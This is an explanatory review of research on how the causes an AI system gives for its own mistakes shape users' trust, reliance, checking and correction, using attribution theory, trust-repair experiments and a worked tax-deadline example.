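# How the way an AI explains its own errors changes how users correct it

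## What an AI's explanation of its error is, and what counts as correcting it

An error explanation is a statement from an AI system about why it makes or made a mistake. Chatbots, robots and decision aids all give such explanations, some in advance, as a standing notice that certain answers may be wrong, and some only after a user complains. Researchers in robotics and human-computer interaction have mostly asked whether these explanations restore users' trust. But an explanation that helps restore trust may hinder correction, so it also matters what users do next, whether they object, check the answer, supply whatever was missing, rely on the system again, or give up on it.

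Suppose the owner of a small American company asks a chat assistant when "my taxes" are due in 2026. The company is an S corporation, which files its own return, separate from its owner's. The assistant answers April 15, the deadline for individuals. *Your tax "to-do" list*, a calendar from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the US tax agency, gives March 16 for partnerships and S corporations, so an owner who acts on the answer will file the company's return a month late. The owner doubts the answer and asks the assistant why it gave that date.

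The assistant might offer a fixed-limit explanation ("I'm unreliable on tax dates, and I will go on getting some of them wrong"), a missing-context explanation ("I didn't know you were filing for an S corporation"), or a misunderstanding explanation ("I took 'my taxes' to mean your personal return. Tell me if you meant the company's"). Each fits the wrong answer, and the owner can't tell from the wording which is true.

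The explanations differ in the cause they give. Attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge what caused an outcome, supplies most of the terms for describing these causes: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the system), stability (whether it will last) and scope (how much of what the system does it affects). The last column of the table adds who could remove the cause.

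| Explanation | Locus | Stability | Scope | Who could remove the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-limit: "unreliable on tax dates" | Internal | Lasting | All questions about tax dates | The developer; the user can only work around it |
| Missing-context: "didn't know about the S corporation" | External, in the inputs | Ends when the fact arrives | Questions that turn on the missing fact | The user, by supplying it |
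| Misunderstanding: "took 'my taxes' to mean your personal return" | Between the two parties | Ends with a clearer message | This request, and others as loosely worded | Either one: the user by rewording, the system by asking |

The table sorts replies by their wording, so a small change can move a reply to another cell. "You never told me it was an S corporation" attributes the error to the owner, while "I should have asked which return you meant" attributes the same gap to the assistant. Some replies fit two rows. If the assistant writes that its training data stop before the 2026 calendar came out, it is reporting both a lasting limit and missing information. The last column is enough for the owner's purposes, because someone who can paste in the calendar can treat the problem as missing context, whatever its origin inside the model.

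*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes a scheme that sorts robot errors by remedy into four types: system, design, expectation and user errors. The remedy for system and design errors is to fix the fault or redesign the interaction. Explanation and training are for expectation and user errors, which come from what the person expected or did. A chat assistant can produce an explanation for any of the four, including system and design errors, which an explanation can't fix.

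### Explanations, apologies, denials and promises

An explanation of an error usually comes with other responses to it. The robotics literature treats explanation as one kind of trust repair, an attempt to restore trust after a failure, and *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists it with apologies, denials and promises. Theorists expect an apology to restore trust by encouraging forgiveness and an explanation to restore it by informing. A denial rejects the error or the responsibility for it, and a promise concerns future conduct. In the tax case, "I'm sorry" is an apology, "April 15 is correct" is a denial and "I'll get it right next time" is a promise, and none of them gives a cause for the error.

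In practice the four occur together. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) divides an apology into twelve components, of which explanation is only one. Its example is a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book. "I was checking my phone" is the explanation. The word "sorry", the admission of carelessness, the resolve to keep the phone away and the offer to replace the book are separate components, and any of them might placate the customer.

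Experimenters who want to measure the effect of an explanation therefore have to separate it from what usually accompanies it, such as a promise or a report that the problem is fixed, and not all of them do. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares a short explanation with a long one after a robot delivers to the wrong room. In the short version, the robot says it mixed up the room numbers. In the long version, it says that a smudge on its cameras confused the system, that a staff member has cleaned the lens, and that "this won't happen again". Besides being longer, the second explanation blames dirt instead of the robot, says the cause is gone, and ends with a promise. If people trusted the robot more after the long explanation, any of these differences could be the reason.

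In a cleaner design by Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, a robotic teammate in a task resembling a first-person shooter failed to detect an approaching enemy, then offered an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Expressing regret was crucial for restoring trust, and combining it with an explanation worked best. This gives some reason to suspect that apologies account for part of the effect that some studies attribute to explanations. The experiment measured trust, though, and regret gives users nothing to check or supply, so the ranking could well be different for correction.

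The cause an AI gives for its error also affects how well the explanation repairs its perceived trustworthiness. In Kox (2025), a virtual human or robot partner led participants into a hazard during a simulated military mission. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired only perceived ability. The table above has no row for deliberate choices, but a chat assistant could also cite one, for instance by writing that it skipped a clarifying question to keep the answer short.

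*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, discusses the objection that a chatbot can't really apologise, because an apology, as a speech act, seems to require beliefs and intentions, and a chatbot arguably has neither. This objection applies less to explanations. A statement about why a chatbot got a date wrong is true or false, and a user can act on it, whether or not the chatbot has beliefs or intentions.

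### What the user can do next

The owner now has five broad options. Pushback means telling the assistant that the answer is wrong, or challenging it to justify the answer. Verification means checking the date against a source other than the assistant, such as the tax agency's calendar. The owner can also supply information ("it's an S corporation"), rely on the assistant again, or abandon it and ask an accountant. The owner can combine these options, for example by looking up the date first and then citing the calendar when pushing back.

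Each explanation makes some of these responses look more sensible than others. After the fixed-limit reply, the owner has little reason to reword the question and good reason to check every date or go elsewhere. After the missing-context reply, the obvious response is to supply the fact and ask again. This may correct the error, but the assistant could also learn about the S corporation and then answer June 15. That is also a real deadline, for certain individual taxpayers, but it is even further from the right date. An owner who found the explanation convincing may well accept the new date.

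Users' trust in an assistant can rise while they correct fewer of its errors. Suppose an assistant gives a hundred answers, ten of them wrong, and its owner checks half at random, catching five errors on average. The assistant then explains one of its mistakes so plausibly that the owner's rating of it rises from 4 to 5 out of 7, and the owner starts checking only one answer in five. The owner now catches two errors on average, although the assistant's accuracy hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but experiments with automated aids have found that explaining why an aid errs can raise reliance on it beyond what its accuracy warrants.

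### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it, while reliance means acting on a system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that either can occur without the other, since a person may have to use a system they don't much trust. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe several experiments in which the two diverged. In one, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot, and their reported trust differed so much from their behaviour that the experimenters coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

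Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Under-reliance gets less attention, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both in a question-answering game in which each team could consult two AIs. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help (under-reliance), and the AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct (over-reliance). But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Asking a second chatbot is an easy way to check the first, but agreement between them can lead a person to abandon a right answer.

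Accepting and rejecting are all-or-nothing. For numerical answers there is a graded measure, weight of advice, which comes from experiments in which a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

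Suppose you guess from a photograph that someone weighs 70 kg, an adviser says 80 kg, and you settle on 75 kg. The weight of advice is then (75 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.5, where 0 means you ignored the advice and 1 means you adopted it fully. Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. The measure also applies to advice from AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making forecasts moved on average 38% of the way towards the recommendation of a company's AI.

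An average weight of advice can mislead. Love and colleagues note that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean of 0.3 without ever having compromised. In their experiment, 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange pixels with a bot's help, and simple averaging described most of them best. The formula also doesn't include the true answer. If the person in the photograph weighs 80 kg, your move to 75 was too small, and if they weigh 70 kg you should not have moved, but the score is 0.5 in both cases. Many errors also can't be partly corrected. An owner who starts from April 15, hears March 16 from an accountant and settles on March 31 scores 0.5 too, but still misses the deadline.

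### Why correction needs its own measures

Correction is more than the absence of over-reliance, because a right final answer doesn't show how the person reached it. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) in effect equates the two by defining over-reliance as a failure to correct a wrong prediction. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on people's reliance on AI advice, and the most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decision. Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis observe that the traditional way of scoring over- and under-reliance doesn't measure whether people spotted an error, in the advice or in their own judgement, and then corrected it.

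A newer pair of measures handles part of this better. Relative AI reliance counts people who start wrong and switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance counts people who start right and reject wrong advice. Both require that the person and the system disagree at first. If the owner had also believed that the date was April 15, both the owner and the assistant would have been wrong, and checking a calendar would have corrected both. Neither measure would count this clear correction, because the two agreed at the start. Weight of advice would be undefined, because the advice equals the first estimate and the denominator is zero. Of the three scoring schemes in the review, only the least common, used in two of the 22 studies, has a separate label for this case ("beneficial under-reliance").

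The design of the experiments adds to the problem, because 20 of the 22 had participants decide, see the advice and then decide again. In its basic form, this design lets people change their own answer but not reply to the AI.

At least three things need recording: whether the user noticed the error, whether they objected, and whether the repair was right. Harland and colleagues observe that a system can't apologise for a failure until it has detected the failure or someone has reported it, and with a chat assistant that person is often the user. Judging the repair requires comparing it with the true answer, because the new answer may also be wrong, as June 15 was.

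None of these can substitute for the others. An owner who looks up the date and files on March 16 has noticed the error and repaired it, but the chat log contains no objection. Researchers also need to count objections to correct answers, because an owner who takes a fixed-limit explanation seriously and disputes every date will catch more of the wrong ones but may also persuade the assistant to change some correct ones.

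## What attribution theory predicts

An owner who believes the assistant is bad at tax dates will expect more wrong dates from it, while one who believes it only lacked a fact will expect the next answer to be right once it has that fact. This link between perceived cause and expectation is the core of Weiner's (1985) theory of motivation, which *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* develops mainly for exams and other tests of achievement.

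### From cause to expectation

Attribution starts when a person wants to understand an event, particularly a failure. People look for the cause partly out of curiosity and partly so they can act on it. Someone who knows why they did badly on an exam can try to change the cause before the next one.

They then classify the cause by its locus, stability and controllability. If you row across a lake easily, you might credit the narrowness of the lake, which won't change by tomorrow, or a helpful wind, which may have dropped by then. Both causes are external, but only the first is stable. A cause is controllable if someone could have changed it at will. Tiredness and lack of effort are both internal and temporary, but a person can decide to try harder and usually can't decide to be less tired.

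What people expect next time depends on the cause's stability, or whether it lasts. Earlier psychologists had credited locus, or whether the cause is internal or external, because people who win at a game of skill tend to expect another win, while people who win at a game of chance often expect a loss. But skill is both internal and lasting, and luck is neither, so this comparison can't show which property matters. Effort separates the two properties because it is internal but can change. A student who fails for lack of work but means to work harder has little reason to expect another failure, even though the cause was internal.

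Weiner states as a law that people who attribute an outcome to a stable cause become more certain it will happen again, while people who attribute it to an unstable cause either keep the same expectation or start to expect something different. The 1985 paper lists a dozen studies that fit this law. In half of them, the researchers manipulated the cause instead of only asking people what they thought it was. Weiner conceded that none of the studies was definitive but found their agreement compelling. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner calls the links between causes and expectations "definitively replicable".

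Most of those studies had students predict performance at puzzles, exams or imaginary jobs. Folkes's 1984 study of faulty products, which Weiner also describes, is the closest case to a faulty AI answer. Consumers who blamed a stable cause, such as a bad company, wanted a refund, while those who blamed an unstable one, such as a bad shipment, preferred an exchange. A refund resembles abandoning the assistant, and an exchange resembles asking it again. Neither involves checking the replacement, though, and checking is often the most important step when a chatbot gives a second answer.

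If Weiner is right, the owner should expect about the same from the next answer whether the assistant says "I misread your question" or "your question was ambiguous", because both causes are likely to be temporary, even if the owner likes the assistant less after the second. But this depends on how the listener sees the cause, and people can classify the same cause differently. Some people think of luck as a passing accident, others as a lasting trait. Ability seems stable to someone who thinks of it as aptitude, but not to someone who thinks it can grow with learning.

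Weiner was less sure about scope, the difference between failing at maths because of low mathematical aptitude and failing because of low intelligence. The distinction is plausible, but no study up to 1985 had found that ordinary people use it to sort causes. If AI users ignore it too, an assistant that admits to being unreliable on tax dates could lose their confidence on everything else.

### Causes that lie between two parties

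A misunderstanding is hard to classify as either an internal or an external cause. In *Beyond Internal and External*, Eberly, Holley and colleagues argue that some causes belong to the relationship between two people and can't be explained by what either of them did alone. Their example is an employee who misses a deadline because she and her supervisor didn't communicate clearly. Either person can try to address such a cause, but the attempt works only if the other responds. Eberly and colleagues also expect people who see a cause this way to be unsure what to do, because they have to guess how the other person will react.

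These propositions are about colleagues at work, and extending them to chatbots is speculative. They suggest that "I misunderstood you" will prompt the owner to reword the question only if the owner can tell what wording would help. "Tell me if you meant the company's return" shows the owner what to clarify.

Eberly and colleagues also use the psychologist Harold Kelley's model to describe how people work out a cause for themselves. People ask whether others get the same result, whether it happens every time, and whether it happens only in this setting. Suppose other people get correct dates from the assistant, but this owner keeps getting wrong ones and has no such trouble with an accountant. That pattern points to a problem in how the owner and the assistant communicate. But an owner who has had only one conversation and received one wrong date has nothing to compare it with, so the assistant's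 explanation may be the only evidence about the cause.

### Repairing trust by changing the perceived cause

Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, applied Weiner's three properties to the repair of trust. How much less trustworthy a failure makes someone look depends on what others think caused it. Zhang (2021), a thesis on trust repair by robots, summarises the implications. Someone whose ability is in doubt benefits if others blame an outside cause, or an aspect of ability that is temporary or beyond the person's control. Someone whose integrity is in doubt benefits if others blame an outside cause or a temporary internal one. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) similarly proposes that extensive apologies, compensation and structural change restore trust by making the cause seem unlikely to recur, which makes the offender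 seem fair.

The advice about stability has more support than the advice about locus. In *An attributional analysis of social accounts*, Lee and Robinson (2000) expected accounts of a bad event to be most effective when they cited external, unstable, specific and uncontrollable causes. Managers did rate accounts citing unstable causes as more effective, but they rated those citing external or uncontrollable causes as less effective.

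The conflict with Tomlinson and Mayer may be smaller than it looks. Their model concerns the cause a person comes to believe, whereas the managers were judging what someone had said. Blaming an external cause helps the speaker only if listeners believe it, and listeners can see why a speaker would want to blame one. Zhang notes that people who make excuses can come across as deceptive and self-absorbed.

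### The accountant who misfiled a tax return

The best-known human comparison is *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006). In the study, 189 college students played a manager deciding whether to hire an accountant. Each student watched one of four videotaped scenarios in which the candidate had misfiled a tax return for a previous employer. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When an Apology is Most Effective*, the return had understated a client's capital gains, and the interviewer attributed this either to incompetence or to deliberate misreporting. The candidate always apologised, but she either took all the blame or put part of it on her managers. When she shared the blame, she said they had not instructed her properly (if accused of incompetence) or had pressured her to misreport (if accused of dishonesty).

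Students trusted a woman accused of incompetence more if she took all the blame. When she was accused of dishonesty instead, they trusted her more if she put some of the blame on her managers.

The reasoning behind this result comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), which starts from the observation that people weigh good and bad evidence about competence differently. A competent person can have a bad day, but an incompetent one can't produce excellent work, so one success is much stronger evidence than one failure. The opposite is true of honesty, because dishonest people behave honestly when it suits them, while people assume that honest ones never steal. A single theft is therefore enough to mark someone as dishonest. A candidate who admits to a mistake of competence does little damage to her reputation, and her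 apology signals that she means to do better. A candidate who admits to dishonesty confirms a trait that people regard as nearly permanent. She has little to lose by blaming an outside cause, although Kim and colleagues point out that this is also when people are least likely to believe one.

In Weiner's terms, observers attribute a single failure of competence to an unstable cause, meaning one that can change over time, unless they learn otherwise. Admitting the failure does little harm to whoever made it, because observers don't conclude that it will recur.

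The 2004 paper tested apology against denial with the same scenario and 200 students. Apology generally worked better for failures of competence, and denial for failures of integrity. This pattern appeared in ratings of the candidate's integrity, in willingness to hire her and in the duties students would give her, but not in ratings of her competence. That makes the result harder to apply to chatbots, since most of their errors look like failures of competence. In a second experiment, the students also learned whether the candidate was guilty. An earlier apology served her better if she was, and an earlier denial if she wasn't. A user who can look up the facts can likewise find out whether a chatbot's explanation was true.

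Other evidence complicates the advice about integrity. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 participants about an organisation's ethical failure. An apology repaired trust better than an excuse in one respect, because people found it more credible, but did worse in another.

The students in the accountant experiments rated trust and said whether they would hire her, but they had no chance to correct the return. Their trust ratings didn't reflect how useful her explanation would be for preventing further errors. "My managers hadn't instructed me properly" is close to a missing-context explanation, and it repaired trust less well than plain self-blame, even though it is more useful to a new employer, who could respond by training her on the relevant rules.

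### Two predictions for machines

Researchers have made opposite predictions about what happens when a machine takes the blame. On one view, people treat machines as social actors and respond to them as they have learned to respond to other people. Zhang adds that people seldom credit machines with moral motives, so they should see a robot's technical failures as failures of competence. If the accountant result also applies to robots, the robot should then accept responsibility. *Who's Sorry Now* cites earlier work in which robots that accepted responsibility, with statements like "There was a failure in my speech module", kept users' trust better than robots that shifted the blame.

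On the other view, people think a machine's ability is fixed. A competent accountant can have a bad day and learn from it, so admitting an error does her little harm. If users think a machine can do neither, they should take its admission as a sign of a permanent defect and, by Weiner's law, expect the error again. Zhang also suggests that people who see machines as "more fixed and less changeable" may doubt that a spoken repair will lead to better performance.

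*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides evidence that fits the second view, though its experiments contain no explanations. In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers predicting how well business students had done. Some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw how those turned out, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus on ten more cases, a measure of reliance on the model. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

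Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cite the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's earlier suggestion that people think algorithms are bound to err while humans are capable of perfection. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, attribute people's avoidance of algorithms partly to a belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. But the model in the admissions study was a forecasting formula, and nobody could tell it what it had missed. A chat assistant that accepts a correction mid-conversation may seem more able to learn, whether or not it has changed for the next user.

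People may also forgive a machine and still expect it to fail. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports that consumers forgive a brand more readily for an algorithm's error than for a human's, because they attribute less mind to the algorithm and hold it less responsible. They are less forgiving when the algorithm seems human or uses machine learning. Forgiving an algorithm's error is compatible with the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because responsibility depends largely on whether the cause was controllable, while expectations of further failure depend on whether the cause will last. A questionnaire that measures only trust may mix judgments of responsibility with expectations of failure.

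It is also unclear which causes count as internal to a machine. *Who's Sorry Now* included an apology that attributed a biased answer to biased training data. A user could interpret this as self-blame, since the data shaped the system, or as blame on whoever collected the data. The user can't tell from either interpretation whether the bias will persist.

Each prediction could hold for a different kind of machine. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), a human-like agent repaired trust better by blaming itself, and a machine-like agent did so better by blaming something external. However, a review of robot experiments by Esterwood and Robert, cited in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), found no consistency in the effects of trust repair.

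If admitting fault confirms that the AI has a defect, users will trust it less but have more reason to check its answers. The admission could therefore help them catch more errors even if it fails to repair trust.

### A rule for when to check

Weiner's law gives the direction in which an expectation moves. How far it has to move before a sensible user stops checking depends on what errors and checks cost. The rule is to check an answer when

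probability of error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose, for illustration, that an uncaught error costs the owner $50, and a check costs $2 of the owner's time and always catches the error, which is then free to fix. An answer is worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above the threshold of 2 / 50, or 4%. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and the owner can't tell which answers are risky, each unchecked answer loses $5 on average, so the owner should check every answer at $2 each. A believable fixed-limit explanation doesn't change this policy.

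Suppose the errors fall mainly where the assistant lacks context. It lacks context on 20% of tasks and errs on 42% of those, but it errs on only 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 10% (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10). An owner who can recognise the risky tasks should check only those, because the expected loss is $21 on each of them and $1 on each of the others. The owner could instead supply the missing fact. If that lowered the error rate to 2%, an expected loss of $1 would remain, so supplying the fact would beat checking only if it took less than $1 of the owner's time.

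Finally, suppose the assistant explains that it misunderstood the owner, the two clear this up, and the owner now believes the error rate is 2% on every task. That is below the threshold, so the owner stops checking. If the rate is still 10%, the owner loses an expected $5 per task, when checking would have cost $2.

| What the owner believes | Tasks checked out of 100 | Expected cost if the belief is true | Expected cost if errors are really spread evenly at 10% |
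|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit: 10% errors throughout | 100 | $200 | $200 |
| Missing context: 42% errors on a known fifth, 2% elsewhere | 20 | $120 | $440 |
| Misunderstanding cleared up: 2% errors throughout | 0 | $100 | $500 |

The more reassuring explanations save money when they are true but cost far more when they are false. If *q* is the probability that the misunderstanding has gone, the expected error rate is 0.02*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*), which is below the 4% threshold only when *q* is above 0.75. The owner should therefore be more than 75% sure of the explanation before giving up checks. If an uncaught error costs $200, the threshold falls to 1%, and the owner should keep checking even if the misunderstanding has certainly gone, because the error rate would still be 2%.

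## Experiments in which the system blames itself or something outside it

One prediction is that machines do better to blame themselves, and the other is that they do better to blame something else. Kim and Song tested the two against each other in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, in which 193 people played an investment game with advice from an AI agent. The game had five rounds of eight choices, so the researchers could follow trust as it grew, fell after bad advice and recovered after an apology.

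Kim and Song varied how human the agent seemed and where it put the blame, as Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022) describe in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*. The human-like agent had a human icon and called itself "I", while the machine-like agent had a picture of a computer and called itself an "algorithm". Each agent either accepted full responsibility for the bad advice or accepted part of it and blamed the rest on something external, such as an abnormality in the environment.

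Trust recovered better when the human-like agent took all the blame and when the machine-like agent took only part of it, so each prediction held for one kind of agent. But even the agents that blamed something else accepted some responsibility. An adviser can also plausibly blame the stock market for a bad prediction, because prices often move for reasons no adviser could have known, whereas a chat assistant that gives the wrong tax deadline has nothing similar to blame.

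### Reliance after a bad estimate

Kim and Song's result concerns trust. The main evidence that blaming something outside the system also changes reliance comes from two advice-taking experiments described in *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of a 2026 paper. Participants did an objective task (estimating a weight) or a subjective one (scoring attractiveness) with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates, made a large error, and then said nothing, apologized without giving a cause, or apologized and gave one. The experimenters measured how weight of advice (how much participants used the advice) and confidence in the advice changed after the apology.

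When the AI blamed itself, it said the tool did not yet support specific features in the image. When it blamed something outside itself, it said the information it was given had not included similar images.

People were less forgiving of the AI than of the human expert. Weight of advice fell by 0.45 for an AI that erred and apologised, and by 0.34 for a human who did the same. If your first estimate is 10 kg from the adviser's, a fall of 0.45 means you move 4.5 kg less towards the advice than before. A bare apology from the AI didn't significantly restore reliance or confidence.

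Giving a cause restored some reliance in the weight task but not in the attractiveness task. In the weight task, blaming the data restored more reliance than blaming the tool. OwnYourAI reports an F statistic of 55.27 for this difference, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But F depends on the number of participants as well as the gap between groups, so it doesn't show how much more people relied on the AI.

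Giving a cause had no significant effect on people's confidence in the advice, although those who were more confident generally relied on it more. A questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour. An experiment described by TU Dortmund, with 261 people whose chat agent had failed, also found a difference between stated trust and behaviour. Apologies and follow-up questions restored stated trust about as well as explanations of the system's output did, but more people kept using the agent after the explanations.

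The difference between the tasks may arise because reliance on the AI fell further in the weight task, which left more of it to restore. OwnYourAI attributes the larger drop to people's higher expectations of an AI when it makes objective estimates.

According to OwnYourAI, blaming the data works better because users assume an AI's competence is fixed, so they take self-blame as confirmation of a defect. But the two causes hardly differ in practice. Only the developer can fix either one, and if the next picture resembles the one the AI got wrong, both are equally good reasons to doubt the next estimate. The self-blaming version also hinted at improvement with the word "yet", which should have helped. Perhaps people took "yet" as a warning that the tool still couldn't do the job.

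### Studies that favour self-blame

Mahmood and colleagues studied voice assistants and reached the opposite conclusion. Their 37 participants, 29 of them women, shopped online with five simulated assistants in turn. Each assistant misunderstood a word with two meanings, for instance by confusing a hair bow with an archery bow. When the participant clicked "No, this is incorrect", the assistant asked them to try again and then suggested the right item. Four of the assistants apologised only after making this suggestion, and the fifth never apologised.

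The apologies were either serious or joking, and they either accepted the blame or shifted it. In the serious self-blaming version, the assistant said it had confused the items because several matched the keyword, and added, "From time to time, I have difficulty distinguishing between homonyms." In the serious blame-shifting version, it said "The engineering team must have made an error" in the previous night's update. The joking versions added lines such as "we understand ones and zeros better".

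Participants rated each assistant on five-point scales:

| Rating | Serious, own blame | Serious, engineers' blame | Joking, own blame | No apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.22 | 3.61 | 3.78 | Not significantly different from serious, own blame |
| Likeability | 4.26 | 3.60 | 3.68 | 3.81 |

The assistant that seriously blamed itself scored higher on both ratings than the other two apologising assistants in the table. The joking one also blamed itself but scored only slightly higher than the one that blamed the engineers, so tone mattered as well as blame. Participants were more willing to use the assistant again if it never apologised (3.81) than if it seriously blamed the engineers (3.24). No other difference on this question was significant, so self-blame had no clear advantage there.

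The two serious apologies also differed in how well they explained the error. The "homonyms" explanation fits what the participant had just seen and identifies a kind of word to watch for next time, such as "bow". Blaming a faulty update is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the second attempt worked. The higher ratings may reflect the better explanation as much as the acceptance of blame. The experiment can't show any effect on correction, because participants heard the apology after they had reported the error and seen it fixed.

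Researchers often cite robot studies in support of self-blame as well. Zhang (2021), in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, showed 291 students videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, answering questions about a prescription. Each student watched up to three videos, which gave 743 usable observations. In most of the videos the robot failed in one of three ways:

- It gave a relevant but wrong response (a logic failure).
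- It gave an irrelevant one (a semantic failure).
- It gave no response (a syntax failure).

The robot then blamed itself in an apology, blamed something else in an apology, denied responsibility or did nothing.

Trust was not significantly higher after self-blame than after outside blame on either of two scales, contrary to Zhang's prediction. On an 11-point scale that emphasised competence, average trust was 7.69 after self-blame and 7.60 after outside blame. On a 7-point scale that emphasised integrity, the averages were 4.71 and 4.53. For competence, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.27 points in favour of outside blame to 0.46 in favour of self-blame, so any real difference is probably small.

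After logic failures, self-blame scored higher than denial, by 8.09 to 7.29 on the competence scale and 4.66 to 4.06 on the integrity scale. Across all failures, denial scored worse on integrity than doing nothing, at 4.25 against 4.64. This is evidence for apologising instead of denying, but later papers can easily overstate it. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* credits Zhang and coauthors with finding that self-blame is the best repair for logic failures, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should handle failures, describes it as a "robust baseline". In the thesis, an apology that blamed something else did about as well as self-blame.

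Zhang also asked students what they thought had caused each failure, which few of these experiments do. Students trusted the robot more if they thought the cause was temporary, but whether they thought it was inside or outside the robot didn't predict trust. Both results fit Weiner's law, although perceived stability explained only about 8% of the variation in trust. Neither kind of apology made the cause seem more temporary than silence did, and denial didn't make it seem more external, so the students apparently formed their own view of the cause regardless of what the robot said.

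The largest experiment found a small advantage for self-blame. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 adults in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil and getting advice that conflicted with what they already knew. The AI doctor then said either that it had retrieved inaccurate information or that the user had provided too little information (a missing-context explanation). The experimenters also varied whether the AI doctor looked human and whether it then offered facts or comfort.

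Trust started at 5.35 on a 7-point scale, fell to 3.19 after the bad advice and rose to 3.88 after the repair. Trust averaged 3.99 when the AI doctor blamed itself and 3.77 when it blamed the user. The difference was statistically significant, but whom the AI doctor blamed accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in trust.

Trust also depended on the kind of support the AI doctor offered along with the blame. When it blamed the user and then offered facts, trust averaged 3.54. The other three combinations of blame and support averaged between 3.98 and 4.00. The most and least trusted of the eight versions both blamed the user. The most trusted (4.38) was a human-looking doctor that offered comfort, and the least trusted (3.36) was a plain chat window that offered facts.

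Chen and colleagues suggest that encouraging users to return to the conversation could resolve some failures of this kind. Returning would be the natural response for users who are told they gave too little information. But participants only read a dialogue and rated it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have supplied more.

### What the systems blamed

The experiments disagree partly because they compare different things under the same two labels.

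| Experiment | Self-blame | Outside blame | Outcome measured | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Song | Full responsibility | Partly something external, such as an abnormality in the environment | Trust | Self-blame if human-like, outside blame if machine-like |
| Weight task, in OwnYourAI | The tool doesn't yet support some image features | The data included no similar images | Weight of advice | Outside blame |
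| Mahmood and colleagues | Trouble with homonyms | The engineers' update | Ratings of the assistant | Self-blame, if serious |
| Zhang | The robot | Something else | Trust | No significant difference |
| Chen and colleagues | Inaccurate information retrieved | Too little information from the user | Trust | Self-blame, slightly |

The weight task counts faulty data as an outside cause, but Chen and colleagues class the use of inaccurate data as an inside one. By their rule, both of the AI's explanations in the weight task would be self-blame, so the experiment would not test outside blame. It would still show that people rely more on an AI that blames its data than on one that blames its features.

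Outside causes also differ in whether they fault the user, whose trust the AI has to regain, or something like the market, which accuses nobody. Mahmood and colleagues describe a driving simulator experiment in which a voice in the car commented on the driving. Drivers felt more at ease, rated the car more highly and paid better attention to the road when the voice blamed the environment than when it blamed them. Both causes were external to the car, so comparing only internal and external blame would have missed this difference.

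To understand correction, it is more useful to ask what the user can do about the cause than whom the system blames. Zhang illustrates self-blame with "Sorry, I was too timid to ask questions" and outside blame with "Sorry, the question was phrased too ambiguously". Both describe an unclear question that nobody clarified, so a user who hears either can reword it, whereas a user who hears that the engineers made an error has nothing to reword. None of these five experiments compares explanations that differ in what the user can do while keeping the blame the same.

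### How human the system seems

Kim and Song explain the mixed results by suggesting that people expect a human-like agent to adapt and a machine-like one to stay as it is. Chen and colleagues report the reverse pattern, in which blaming the user worked better for the human-looking doctor and self-blame worked better for the plain chat window. The doctor's scores were almost the same, at 4.06 when it blamed the user and 4.01 when it blamed itself. The chat window scored 3.49 when it blamed the user and 3.96 when it blamed itself. The experiment therefore contradicts Kim and Song about machine-like agents but provides little evidence about human-like ones.

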